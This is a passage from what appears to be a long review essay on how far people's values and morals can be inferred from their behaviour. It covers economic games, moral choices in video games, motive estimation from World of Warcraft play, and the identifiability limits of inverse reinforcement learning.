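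Lönnqvist and colleagues had expected this. They call an act *value-expressive* if it fits one value or several compatible ones, and *value-ambivalent* if conflicting values could each motivate it. An investor's transfer is value-ambivalent because it can come from goodwill or from hope of a profit. In a separate study of 56 people, choices in the dictator game were strongly value-expressive.

### Values with no link to giving

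If stimulation and self-direction don't show in these games, they might be private concerns that behaviour seldom reveals, or the games might offer no way to act on them. For example, someone who would sacrifice a great deal for independence can't do so when dividing ten dollars with a stranger.

Schwartz's data on voting support the second explanation. He and Marina Barnea analysed a 1990 survey in which Jewish Israelis rated their values and named the party they had voted for two years earlier. Experts judged that the parties differed mainly over individual freedom and the place of religion in the state. Schwartz and Barnea calculated which combination of values best separated the voters of eight parties. Ranking the parties by their voters' scores on this combination gave almost exactly the same order as the experts' ranking on liberalism.

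Tradition correlated with this combination at −0.78, self-direction at 0.51, and stimulation and hedonism at between 0.4 and 0.5. Power had no significant link, and neither did a combined score for universalism and benevolence, although these are the values that matter most when people share money. Three of the values most strongly linked to voting had little or no link to sharing.

The figure for tradition is partly a product of the scale's wording, because the scale asks about devoutness and devout people tend to vote for religious parties. This doesn't apply to self-direction or stimulation. Predictions based on people's values also gave the right party for 51% of voters, a modest improvement on the roughly 40% that would come from always guessing Likud, the largest party in the sample.

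Security had no link to voting either, although Schwartz had expected one. He suggests that Israel's situation led supporters of every party to rate security unusually highly. If nearly everyone holds a value, it can't explain why they act differently, however strongly it influences what they do. The result therefore leaves open whether security influences how people vote.

Economic choices can reveal some of these values if they involve risk rather than sharing. *One and the same?* (Scharfbillig, Cieciuch and Davidov, 2024) surveyed 339 people in Poland and Germany about their values and economic preferences, such as altruism and willingness to take risks. Risk-taking correlated at 0.23 with openness to change and at −0.24 with conservation. Its correlation with stimulation, 0.28, was the study's highest for any single value.

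Scharfbillig and colleagues also point out that money is not a neutral reward. Schwartz's scheme treats wealth as part of power, a self-enhancement value, so any game played for money sets self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Games with other rewards, such as a chance to explore something new or to strengthen a tradition, might reveal different values, but they did not test any.

Poor measurement could also hide a link, since Nezlek's questionnaire used only two questions for most values. Its reliability was 0.30 for tradition and 0.39 for self-direction, out of a maximum of 1. But the power scale was hardly more reliable, at 0.41, and power had the strongest link, while stimulation had the most reliable scale and no significant link. The lack of an outlet explains this pattern better than measurement error.

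### From a correlation to a guess

Nezlek found that prosocial and self-interested students differed most in how they rated power, so power is the value an observer can best infer from their choices. Suppose an observer sees the nine choices of 1,000 such students and guesses that the self-interested ones rate power above average and the prosocial ones below average. If the ratings follow a bell curve with Nezlek's averages and spread, the students divide as follows.

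| | Power above average | Power below average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 310 | 385 | 695 |
| Self-interested | 189 | 116 | 305 |

The observer is right about 385 prosocial and 189 self-interested students, or 57% of the total, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The guesses provide about 0.02 of the one bit needed to determine whether a student is above or below average. The observer has nine choices from each student, and a single choice would usually be less informative.

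Predicting who was prosocial from the students' power ratings alone is no easier than the reverse. An observer who guessed "prosocial" for every student would be right 69.5% of the time. The best possible use of the ratings would raise that to about 69.7%.

For two continuous scores that follow bell curves, a correlation r converts directly into the share of people whom one score places on the correct side of the average on the other:

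share correct = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

Heilman and Kusev found a correlation of 0.26 between self-transcendence and the slider angle. With a correlation that size, the angle would place about 58% of people on the correct side of the median for self-transcendence. Even with a correlation of 0.9, it would misplace about one person in seven.

The calculation is only about whether one value is above or below average. Identifying a person's most important value from the list of ten is much harder, because generous choices can reflect universalism or benevolence, and selfish ones can reflect power, achievement or perhaps hedonism. How people divide money roughly indicates where they fall on the dimension from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. It provides little evidence about which value on either side is responsible, and almost none about the other dimension, openness to change against conservation.

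### Behaviour outside the laboratory

Choices in games correlate weakly with behaviour in ordinary life, as well as with questionnaire answers. In *On the external validity of social preference games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) had the same people play several games and then face natural situations in which they could act for others' benefit. Participants also described their past behaviour. Their choices in the games explained neither kind of behaviour well. Safra and colleagues report that the correlation with behaviour in the field was 0.03. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also reviewed earlier research, where the average correlation was 0.14 and only about 40% of the individual correlations were statistically significant.

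By the formula above, 0.14 means placing 54% of people correctly, and 0.03 means 51%. Watching someone share money in a laboratory is therefore very little help in predicting whether they will help a stranger in the street.

One reply is that researchers expect too much of a single game. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite work by Wang and Navarro-Martinez, who recommend combining responses from several experiments, either repetitions of one game or different games on a related theme. If each game has a correlation v with some outside behaviour, and the games correlate with one another at c, the average of n games has a correlation of

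v × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × c)

Combining several games predicts people's reported values better than a single game does, but not well enough to classify individuals reliably. Choices in a single game have a correlation of 0.14 with reported values. If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between choices in different games, averaging five games raises the correlation with reported values to 0.21. Averaging an unlimited number of games would raise it to 0.26, which would correctly place only 58% of people above or below the median, compared with 50% by guessing.

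The act outside the laboratory is usually a single act too, and just as subject to mood and circumstance. If researchers also averaged many such acts, and these correlated with one another at 0.3, the limit for the earlier literature's average correlation would rise to 0.14 / 0.3, or 0.47. On that assumption, much of the apparent failure of economic games in that literature comes from comparing one noisy act with another. But the same calculation raises the 0.03 from Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, the most systematic test, to only 0.10, so noise doesn't adequately explain their result.

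Safra and colleagues averaged their participants' trust decisions over ten sessions, and at the end asked them for two favours: to let other researchers use their answers to 13 questions about their personal lives, and to comment, unpaid, on the instructions for a future experiment. The averaged decisions did not predict whether participants agreed to either favour. However, each favour was a single yes-or-no answer, and agreeing to give feedback may have more to do with free time than with trust.

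### Is the questionnaire at fault?

Many economists would judge the questionnaire against the games, whereas the discussion so far has treated the questionnaire as the standard that the games fail to meet. These economists infer preferences from choices because giving money away requires a sacrifice that claiming to be generous doesn't. A respondent can give benevolence the highest rating without ever helping anyone. Subtracting each person's average rating, as Nezlek did, doesn't correct for a wish to appear kind.

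In Safra and colleagues' study, neither the games nor the survey questions on trust predicted favours, so that result doesn't support the questionnaire over the games. The voting study isn't an entirely independent test, because the voters reported both their values and their votes.

The best evidence that value ratings are more than flattering self-description comes from experiments that tried to bring values to mind before a game. Nezlek reports that Tao and Au found stronger links between values and giving when they prompted participants to think about their values or themselves. Sagiv and colleagues also made values more salient in their group charity game, and concluded that values influenced what the players did. If the ratings were only flattering self-description, reminders would probably not strengthen their link with giving. But the charity experiment had only 81 participants, so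 this needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment.

Another possible cause is a mismatch between the questions and the game. Schwartz's benevolence scale asks about friends and others close to the respondent, whereas the other player is a stranger. Nezlek therefore added two questions about kindness and trustworthiness towards people in general. The gap between prosocial and self-interested students was 0.29 standard deviations both with and without these questions, so the mismatch explains very little.

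Scharfbillig and colleagues' survey is more revealing because it measured values and economic preferences by the same method, so differences between what people say and what they do should not have weakened the correlation between the two. Yet the strongest correlation, between altruism and self-transcendence, was only 0.32. The values questions seem to measure how people broadly rank their life goals, and the preference questions their readiness to give something up in a particular kind of situation.

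Choices in games depend on what players believe about their partner's values as well as on their own values. In *The added value of perceived values*, people played a prisoner's dilemma after being told what their partner valued, and those told that the partner prioritised self-transcendence cooperated more. An observer who took this extra cooperation as a sign of the player's own benevolence would be mistaken.

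Neither measure can therefore serve as ground truth for the other without qualification. Game choices better predict how someone will divide money with a stranger under similar rules. A questionnaire at least covers the right subject when the goal is to learn what a person puts first across work, family and politics. The measure chosen as the standard limits the score that any observer can achieve. If prosocial and self-interested people differ in their reported concern for power by as little as Nezlek found, even an observer who identifies their social value orientation perfectly will be wrong about that concern more than 40% of the time.

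## Do players show their own morals in video games?

Most players behave decently in video games, even when a game lets them do otherwise. It is much less certain that their choices show which moral concerns matter most to them. Researchers who compared moral questionnaires with recorded play drew conclusions that conflict more than their data do. Video games offer a wider range of choices than economic games, since players can obey, betray or rescue someone instead of only dividing money.

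### Moral questionnaires and recorded play

The questionnaire in these studies comes from Moral Foundations Theory and scores each person on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Mirrored morality*, Weaver and Lewis (2012) had 75 people fill it in and then play the first act of Fallout 3, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war, while their moral decisions were recorded. Most players chose the moral option and treated the game's characters much as they would treat real people. Questionnaire scores also predicted differences in players' decisions. But the link could be weak, because in a sample of 75 a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to be statistically significant. A correlation of that size would place only 57% of players on the correct side of the average.

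Joeckel, Bowman and Dogruel's *Gut or Game?* (2012) reported that players tended to uphold the moral foundations they rated highest. They chose almost at random on the foundations they cared least about, perhaps to try out different outcomes. The same team then studied 54 Germans and 62 Americans, with average ages of 67 and 68, who had little experience of games (Dogruel, Joeckel and Bowman, *Elderly people and morality in virtual worlds*, 2012). They used the Neverwinter Nights tools to build a small medieval world in which five characters each described a situation where they might violate one of the foundations. The player told each character whether to go ahead. Participants approved 16% of violations of the foundation they rated highest and 56% of violations of the one they rated lowest.

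That looks like strong evidence that people bring their own moral priorities into a game, but the number of people who approved the violation varied greatly across the five stories. It also varied greatly across the scenarios in a later study of students in England.

| Foundation | Violations by older Germans | Violations by older Americans | Violations by students in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 25% | 10% | 4% |
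| Fairness | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| Loyalty | 67% | 45% | 31% |
| Authority | 72% | 34% | 33% |
| Purity | 65% | 32% | 9% |
| Liberty | | | 4% |

Both the Germans and the Americans in Dogruel and colleagues' study rated care and fairness highest on average and violated them least. Suppose that everyone rated care or fairness highest and one of the other three foundations lowest, in equal numbers, and that these ratings had no influence on their choices. Given the averages for the five stories, people would still violate their highest-rated foundation about 12% of the time and their lowest-rated about 51% of the time. That 39-point gap is almost the same as the 40-point gap the researchers found, and the match is equally close within each country.

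This is a rough check, because the paper doesn't give the number of people who rated each foundation highest. But it shows that the result could come from the stories rather than from differences between people. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare people's responses to the same story. The comparison between countries gives little reason to expect a link between values and choices, since the Germans rated care and fairness higher than the Americans did but approved more violations of both. *Gut or Game?* also compared each player's highest and lowest foundations, so the same objection may apply to it.

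### The study that found no link

Hodge, Taylor and McAlaney (2019), in *(A)morally Demanding Game?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They recruited 115 students and analysed data from 101, who filled in the questionnaire and then played a game designed for the study. The game had one scenario for each foundation, including liberty, which some versions of the theory add as a sixth. In the care scenario, heavy books have fallen on someone, and the player can help or drop more books on them. In the authority scenario, a general orders the player to sort out some scuffed boots, which the player can polish or damage further.

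The students upheld an average of 5.19 of the six foundations. For each foundation, Hodge and colleagues tested whether students who rated it highest or lowest chose differently from the rest. None of the six tests was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that real-life morality was not related to choices in the game.

The paper doesn't report the counts, but only one set of counts fits its percentages and test statistics. For care, fairness and liberty, "valued it more" in this table means rating the foundation highest. For the other three, it means not rating it lowest.

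| Foundation | Violations by students who valued it more | Violations by students who valued it less |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0 of 52 | 4 of 49 |
| Fairness | 0 of 33 | 2 of 68 |
| Liberty | 2 of 25 | 2 of 76 |
| Authority | 23 of 79 | 10 of 22 |
| Loyalty | 21 of 71 | 10 of 30 |
| Purity | 1 of 42 | 8 of 59 |

In five of the six scenarios, students who valued the foundation less violated it more often. None of the four students who hurt the injured person had rated care highest. This was the most extreme result possible with only four violations, but its p-value was 0.052, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The test for care therefore could not have confirmed a link, however strong it was.

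Pooling the six scenarios gives a better test. If the choices were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the same students made all six choices, so the choices were not fully independent and the result is only suggestive. Hodge and colleagues also found that students with higher care scores made more moral choices overall, although the six scores together did not predict choices reliably.

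The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Dogruel and colleagues' main result overstates the evidence for a link between a person's moral foundations and their choices in games, and Hodge and colleagues' conclusion overstates the evidence against one. A weak link would fit the data from both studies and the result from Fallout 3.

Other differences between the studies could matter too. The older participants had little experience of games, while the students had played for nearly eight years on average and may have learned to treat a game as separate from life. Dogruel and colleagues gave the questionnaire after the game, when participants might have adjusted their answers to fit what they had just done. The other two teams gave it beforehand, which may have reminded players of their morals. The questionnaire is also imprecise, with reliabilities as low as 0.55 on a scale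 from 0 to 1, so some people may have scored highest on a foundation by chance.

### What players do in *Detroit: Become Human*

Commercial games have far more players than any laboratory study has participants, and some publish their players' choices. Detroit: Become Human, an interactive drama about androids, displays worldwide statistics on its players' decisions, as Holl (2019) notes in *Rise of the machines*. Holl and Melzer (2021) used these statistics in *Moral Minds in Gaming* and classed 73% of the game's decisions as morally relevant. Many of these involved harm or authority. Players generally preferred the moral option, and did so more often when they had little time to decide or when nonhuman characters were involved.

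Totals of this kind don't show how individual players chose across scenes. If 60% of players spare one character and 60% spare another, we can't tell whether the same people spared both. The totals also come without a questionnaire that could connect the choices to players' values. They can show how much a scene influences what players do, but the rushed scenes may have differed from the others in more than the time players had to choose.

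*Kill or Spare* tested time pressure directly in an experiment where 101 people played four chapters of the same game, with up to 13 moral decisions. Here too, time pressure increased the share of moral choices. An observer comparing a hurried player with an unhurried one could therefore mistake the effect of time pressure for a difference in character.

In *I Don't Want To Shoot The Android*, Arrambide, MacArthur and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 players of *Detroit: Become Human* and gave them the moral foundations questionnaire. They concluded that players translate their real-life moral intuitions into decisions in the game. Interviews can reveal a player's reasons, which a record of choices can't, but 19 people are too few to show how well one could infer a stranger's values from play alone.

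### Roles, curiosity and rewards

A player's choices may not reflect their own values because they are playing a character. *Kill or Spare* tested this by describing the character as moral to some participants, as immoral to others, and not at all to a third group. Players mostly chose the moral option regardless of the description. A short description from a researcher is therefore not enough to make most people play a villain, but the study is a weak test of roles that players choose themselves and keep up for weeks.

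Such habits do seem to matter. Of Hodge and colleagues' 101 students, 18 reported that they usually played evil characters. After allowing for other differences in gaming experience, these students violated about one more of the six moral foundations than those who usually played good characters. Students who had played many genres also violated more foundations. After a correction for the number of predictors, gaming habits explained about 30% of the variation in students' choices, while their moral foundations explained about 5%. Habits may have predicted choices better partly because students answered the question about evil characters after playing the researchers' game.

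Players can make cruel choices out of curiosity rather than malice. Lange (2014), in *You're Just Gonna Be Nice*, describes enjoying the results of choices she would never make in reality, and complains that other players show too little "moral imagination". A log of her games would contain many cruel acts, but she would have chosen them mostly to see the rest of the story. Ryan (2023) notes that players tend to be good, at least the first time they play a game. An observer who saw only a later playthrough might therefore misjudge the player's morals.

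Players' feelings can help show whether their actions in a game reflect their values. In Weaver and Lewis's study, antisocial behaviour increased players' guilt but did not reduce their enjoyment. The guilt suggests that some of them were acting against their own standards. Dogruel and colleagues found slightly more enjoyment among people who approved more violations, with a correlation of 0.19. People can evidently enjoy doing something in a game that they would condemn elsewhere.

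Games also reward some choices more than others. *Players' Moral Decisions in Virtual Worlds* (Melzer and Holl, 2020) gives the example of a mission in GTA: San Andreas that pays players for driving patients to hospital, regardless of how many pedestrians they run over on the way. The chapter also reports a study in which Krcmar and Cingel had people think aloud while playing Fallout 3. About 54% of the reasoning was moral, such as helping a city because it felt like home, and the other 46% was strategic, such as helping a character in order to earn the game's currency. Since players helped for both kinds of reasons, an observer without their commentary would have trouble telling which kind was behind a choice. Melzer and Holl add that a choice may also be an accident, because the player pressed the wrong button.

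### Morality meters

Some games explicitly reward goodness with a morality meter, which displays how good or evil the player's character has become. If players choose whatever raises the score, their choices reflect the meter more than their morals. Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The effect of morality meters on ethical decision making in video games*, using The Great Fire, a game they had developed. The player is Frankie, an usher in an Australian cinema in the 1940s, who faces a murderous psychopath. The researchers compared three versions of the meter with a version of the game without one.

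When the right choice was obvious, players mostly ignored the meter. At one point, Frankie can rob a homeless person of money that would be useful later. According to Neuroscience News' *Gaming Our Morality*, players were no more willing to steal when the meter labelled stealing as good, although about 10% stole anyway. In ambiguous dilemmas, such as whether to harm one person to save others, the meter influenced choices, especially if its earlier labels had matched players' own moral intuitions.

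This makes it harder to infer values from players' choices. Outside influence has little effect on choices with an obvious answer, but nearly everyone makes them the same way, so an observer learns little about how players differ. Ambiguous choices could separate players with different priorities, but the number on an on-screen meter can change what players choose. To interpret these choices, an observer would at least need to know what the meter displayed.

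In group interviews for a related study, some players treated the meter as a score to maximise and others as moral guidance. Science in Public's *How good or evil are you when gaming?* quotes the researchers' finding that an intuitive meter encouraged players to use it as a guide. A player who always follows the meter may therefore be trying to win points or to do right.

People easily read a motive into a choice, as with the 10% who robbed the homeless person. Thwaites (2023), in *Good vs evil*, writes that about 10% of players will do anything to win. But the theft alone doesn't reveal whether a player wanted the money or shared Lange's wish to see what would happen.

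### The same players in two games

If players' choices depended only on the role or the rewards that a game offers, the same person would behave differently in another game. *Change is Hard* (Chen, Bisberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,830 people who had played at least 50 competitive matches in each of two games from the same company. League of Legends favours players who specialise in a few characters, while Teamfight Tactics favours players who can change plans, because it deals out units partly at random.

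Chen and colleagues measured players' *flexibility*, the range of styles they used, in two games. In League of Legends, they sorted the characters into 21 play styles. Scores could range from about 0.05, for a player who always used one style, to 1, for a player who used all 21 equally. Players who were flexible in one game tended to be flexible in the other, even though the two games rewarded opposite approaches. Flexibility in one game was a more important predictor of flexibility in the other than the player's win rate was. Elite players adapted somewhat to the game they specialised in, but their general tendencies persisted.

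The conflict between the incentives may have been too mild to test these tendencies severely. If the statistical model used the raw flexibility scores, as the size of its errors suggests, moving from 0 to 1 on the scale would lower a player's win rate by only about 0.9 percentage points in League of Legends and raise it by about 3.5 points in Teamfight Tactics. The real incentives may be somewhat larger, because both games match people with opponents of similar skill, which keeps most win rates near 50%.

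The study shows that a way of playing can persist across games, but not that it expresses a value. A person may use many styles out of curiosity, boredom or a wish to help the team, and specialise out of ambition or habit. The study also provides no evidence about moral choices. The closest evidence comes from Hodge and colleagues' study, in which students who usually played evil characters violated more moral foundations in an unfamiliar game. This could reflect a lasting taste for playing villains rather than a lack of scruples.

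### Reading motives from movement in World of Warcraft

Some researchers try to infer what players want rather than what they think is right. In *Beyond Winning and Losing*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018) studied World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game in which players fight monsters, complete quests and join lasting groups called guilds. Their data covered more than 70,000 players over three years and recorded each player's location every ten minutes, along with details such as level and guild. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer the rewards a player pursues from the player's actions.

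Wang and colleagues first chose five possible motives and defined a measurable reward for each. They then calculated Qᵢ(s, a), the total future reward of type i that a player in situation s could expect after moving to zone a, with later rewards counting for less. The overall value of a move is a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + w₅Q₅(s, a)

The weights w are non-negative and add up to one. If players always make the best move for them, the right weights are those that make every recorded move at least as valuable as the alternatives.

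A simplified example with two motives, advancement and teamwork, shows how choices narrow down the weights. Suppose one zone offers 10 units of advancement and 2 of teamwork, and another offers 6 and 8. A player who chooses the second zone must give advancement a weight of at most 0.6. If the same player later chooses a zone with 9 units of advancement and 3 of teamwork over one with 5 and 6, the weight must also be at least 0.43. Real players make choices that no single set of weights can explain, so the method looks for the weights under which players' moves fall least short, in total, of the best moves available.

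For the players as a whole, the method returned these weights.

| Motive | How Wang and colleagues measured the reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of gaining levels, relative to the average | 0.40 |
| Competition | Visits to areas for fighting other players | 0.10 |
| Relationship | Time in the current guild | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Recent visits to zones associated with group play | 0.16 |
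| Escapism | Length of the latest session and number of consecutive days played | 0.12 |

Wang and colleagues take the first weight to mean that advancement makes up 40% of players' motivation. But the rewards have different units, and the paper doesn't describe a common scale. If the researchers had counted visits to competitive areas in tens rather than singly, the same moves would have given competition a weight ten times larger relative to the others. The definitions also overlap, because a visit to a battleground counts towards both competition and teamwork.

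The model predicted 56.5% of players' next moves, compared with 45.9% for a version in which players cared only about advancement. This is decent evidence that players care about more than advancement. Random guesses would rarely be right, since players could often choose among dozens of zones. A more demanding test would compare the model with always guessing that players stay where they are, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often that guess would be right.

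Good predictions also don't show that the motives are correct, and nobody asked these players what they wanted. Wang and colleagues point out that the weights agree with what was already known about the game. For example, guild members put more weight on relationships. But they had defined the relationship reward as time spent in a guild, so the agreement partly follows from that definition.

The weights also changed with the game. In November 2008, an expansion raised the maximum level from 70 to 80, and the weight on advancement rose sharply. Wang and colleagues treat this as a change in motivation, but before the expansion, players at level 70 had no levels left to gain, so their moves could not have shown a wish to advance. They may have had that wish all along. Similarly, someone who values independence can't show it when dividing money with a stranger.

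Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish an unusual intention from poor play, because it assumes that players are good at getting what they want. Some players spent hundreds of hours on solo quests without gaining levels quickly. They may have enjoyed the quests, or they may have wanted to advance and not known how. The researchers suggest that future models should allow for differences in skill.

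### Are motivations easier to read than morals?

Starace and Soule's classifiers identified simulated players' motivations almost perfectly but their moral alignments only about a third of the time. The human studies neither confirm nor refute this gap, because none of them tests both motivations and moral alignments against known categories. The moral foundations studies have questionnaire scores for comparison but only a handful of decisions per player. Wang and colleagues have a very large record of behaviour but no independent measure of players' motives.

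Even if people's morals and motives were equally visible in games, morals could be harder to infer because there is less data on them. Hodge and colleagues observed six moral choices per student, whereas a World of Warcraft player leaves six location records in an hour. If each moral choice had a reliability of 0.11, like a single decision in Safra and colleagues' trust games, all six together would reach only 0.43.

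Hodge and colleagues' comparison of gaming habits with moral foundations comes closest to a direct test, and it favours the view that people's morals are harder to infer from play than motivations like wealth or speed. But a habit of playing evil characters is past behaviour of the same kind as the behaviour it predicts, rather than a motivation, so it had an advantage as a predictor over a questionnaire about right and wrong.

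Games are also likely to show people's goals somewhat more clearly than their morals, because they constantly offer chances to gain levels, money or territory and record the results. A moral standard shows only when a player could reach a goal by means that some people would reject, and most scenes in a game don't offer that choice. In a fair comparison, the same people would fill in questionnaires on both motives and morals before playing, and the game would test their moral standards as often as their goals.

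## Can behaviour settle what someone values, even in principle?

Behaviour alone can't settle what someone values, however long an observer watches. Theorists study this as a question of *identifiability*, meaning whether unlimited behavioural data of a given kind would single out one explanation. Even unlimited data falls short because different values can lead to the same behaviour, choices that seem to reflect a player's values may reflect their beliefs instead, and players make mistakes. An observer can overcome much of this by making assumptions about the player, many of them reasonable, but those assumptions have to come from something other than the behaviour.

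### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues applied to World of Warcraft, represents what a player wants as a *reward function* that gives each move in each situation a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing moves, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to recover the reward function from optimal behaviour, and described all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal. One of them is always a reward of zero for every move. Every policy is optimal under that reward function, so it fits any behaviour, including pressing buttons at random.

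It is easy to exclude the zero reward by decree, but other ambiguities remain. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed that the following change to a reward function R never alters the optimal policy:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here move a takes the player from situation s to situation s′. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one move later counts relative to a reward now. Φ, the *potential*, can assign any number to each situation. The player gains the discounted potential of a situation on arriving and loses its full potential on leaving. Over a whole game these gains and losses cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting situation.

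Suppose a player at a castle gate can either break into the vault immediately and take a little treasure, or fetch the key from the village first and take all of it. The game ends at the vault, and it has a 50% chance of stopping after any move, so γ is 0.5. Giving the village a potential of 8, and the gate and vault a potential of 0, turns the first reward function below into the second.

| Move | Reward for a treasure hunter | Reward for a village lover |
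|---|---|---|
| Gate to village | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| Gate to vault | 2 | 2 |
| Village to vault | 10 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Village to gate | 0 | 0 − 8 = −8 |

The treasure hunter cares only about treasure. The village lover enjoys reaching the village, cares much less about treasure and hates going back to the gate. At the gate, the treasure hunter expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 from going through the village, and the village lover expects 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. Both expect 2 from the direct route. In the village, both prefer the vault to the gate by 7.5. They therefore make the same moves, and if players make a mistake less often when they lose more by it, the two also make the same mistakes equally often.

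An observer who sees only the best route knows even less. The treasure could be worth any amount above 4 to the treasure hunter, and the detour would still be the best choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (Skalse et al., 2022) extended the earlier result by describing every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies in a given task.

Observing a player with the same values in a second game can remove this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers two players who share a reward function but face different rules or discount rates. If the two games differ enough, the players' behaviour determines the reward function except for a constant added to every reward. In the castle example, raising the chance that the game stops after each move to 90% is enough to tell the two players apart. The treasure hunter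 now expects only 0.1 × 10 = 1 from the detour and takes the direct route, while the village lover expects 4.2 and still goes to the village. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition that two games must meet, including when they differ only in the discount rate.

Both results assume that players choose better moves more often, according to a known formula, and that the reward function is the same in both games. The second assumption may fail for a person who plays a hero in one game and a villain in another.

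### Beliefs can look like values

In the ultimatum game, proposers often offer half the money, which many economists have taken as evidence that people value fairness. But a selfish proposer may do the same for fear of rejection. Suppose the players have 10 units to divide, and the proposer believes the other player is certain to accept 5, 80% likely to accept 4 and 60% likely to accept 3. Offering 5 then earns the proposer 5 units on average, compared with 4.8 for offering 4 and 4.2 for offering 3.

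| Offer | Proposer keeps | Believed chance of acceptance | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 60% | 4.2 |

A proposer who cares only about money therefore offers 5, as a fair-minded one would.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, makes this argument with six types of proposer. Selfish proposers maximise their own expected payoff, while fair-minded ones maximise the expected product of the two payoffs. Each kind can hold one of three beliefs about the other player. With 10 units, the types make the following offers.

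| Belief about acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of 0 to 100% for half | 2.5 | 5 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of 0 to 100% for half | 5 | 5 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of 0 to 100% for everything | 5 | 6.67 |

Four of the six types offer exactly half. Two of these are selfish and two are fair-minded, so if all six types are equally common, an even offer is no evidence of whether a proposer is fair-minded. Economists usually address this by assuming what proposers believe, but the assumption can determine the conclusion. An even offer would prove fairness if every proposer held the first belief, and selfishness if every proposer held the third.

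A more cautious researcher can drop the assumption and accept a range of answers. If 10% of proposers offered 2.5, 80% offered 5 and 10% offered 6.67, the share of selfish proposers could be anything from 10% to 90%. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* applies this approach to games of proposal and response. Choices in these games don't generally determine how common each type is, but they set informative limits on it.

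Weak assumptions about beliefs are enough to test whether players are consistent. In *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, Castillo, Cross and Freer assumed only that people welcome a change that raises their own payoff at least as much as the other player's, and that they expect others to feel the same. Under these assumptions, the choices of 69 of the 83 proposers were perfectly consistent, and those of nine more came extremely close. This is good evidence that the proposers had stable aims, but it doesn't show what those aims were, because selfish and fair-minded people can both pass the test.

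### Asking players what they expect

Manski recommends asking people to state their beliefs as probabilities. Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest (2006) used this approach in *Actions and Beliefs*, an experiment with 1,263 Dutch adults who played either the ultimatum or the dictator game for 10 euros. After choosing an offer, each proposer in the ultimatum game estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. The average estimates differed substantially from the actual acceptance rates. A model that used the proposers' own beliefs predicted their offers better than one that assumed they knew the true rates.

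Proposers' stated beliefs depended on how they were asked for. Those who estimated how many people would accept an offer gave lower chances of acceptance than those who estimated how many would reject it. People who disliked inequality more also tended to be more optimistic about acceptance, so a researcher can't treat beliefs as independent of values.

Using people's stated beliefs barely changed the estimates of how much they dislike inequality. Most of the information about this dislike came from dictators, whose offers can't be rejected, and from responders, who know the offer before they decide. Economists therefore don't need to know what players believe in every game if they can also observe the same population making choices that don't require guessing what others will do.

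### The same bet for opposite reasons

Beliefs and aims can completely offset each other, as in this hand of poker. Alice has four of a kind, and only one possible hand would beat her. Bob has just raised with great confidence, and Alice must call or fold. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want him to win because she thinks it would put him in a good mood.

| | Alice thinks Bob has the weaker hand | Alice thinks Bob has the winning hand |
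|---|---|---|
| Alice wants to win money | Call | Fold |
| Alice wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

If Alice calls, she either wants money and expects to win, or wants Bob to win and expects to lose. The call rules out the other two of the four combinations of aim and belief. But if she was equally likely to expect a win or a loss, whatever her aim, the call provides no information about her aim alone. An observer who was 95% sure beforehand that she wanted money should still be 95% sure. That confidence may well be sensible, but it comes entirely from what the observer already knew about poker players.

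Watching her earlier hands may not help, since she might have played to win in order to make Bob's final victory more satisfying. She also has good reasons not to answer honestly if asked about her strategy or feelings. Giving her more options, such as a further raise, could separate these four combinations, but the observer would then have to consider more beliefs she might hold about how Bob would respond and more motives, such as a dislike of risk.

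### When players make mistakes

A chess player who leaves her queen undefended may want to win but have overlooked the threat, or she may want to lose and be choosing her moves skilfully. Most people would find the first explanation more natural, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither the behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations can justify this judgement.

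1. An explanation of behaviour consists of a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is the process that turns what a person wants into what they do, including all their biases and mistakes.
2. For any reward function, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless the observer already knows something about the planner.
3. When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One way to measure the simplicity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.
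4. Some absurd explanations are almost as simple as possible. The person may be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what they do. They may be perfectly irrational and want the reverse, or they may want nothing and simply behave this way. Each explanation takes only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because it has to generate the same behaviour.
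5. A sensible explanation, with believable desires and believable biases, must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. This extra information probably makes it longer than the absurd ones.

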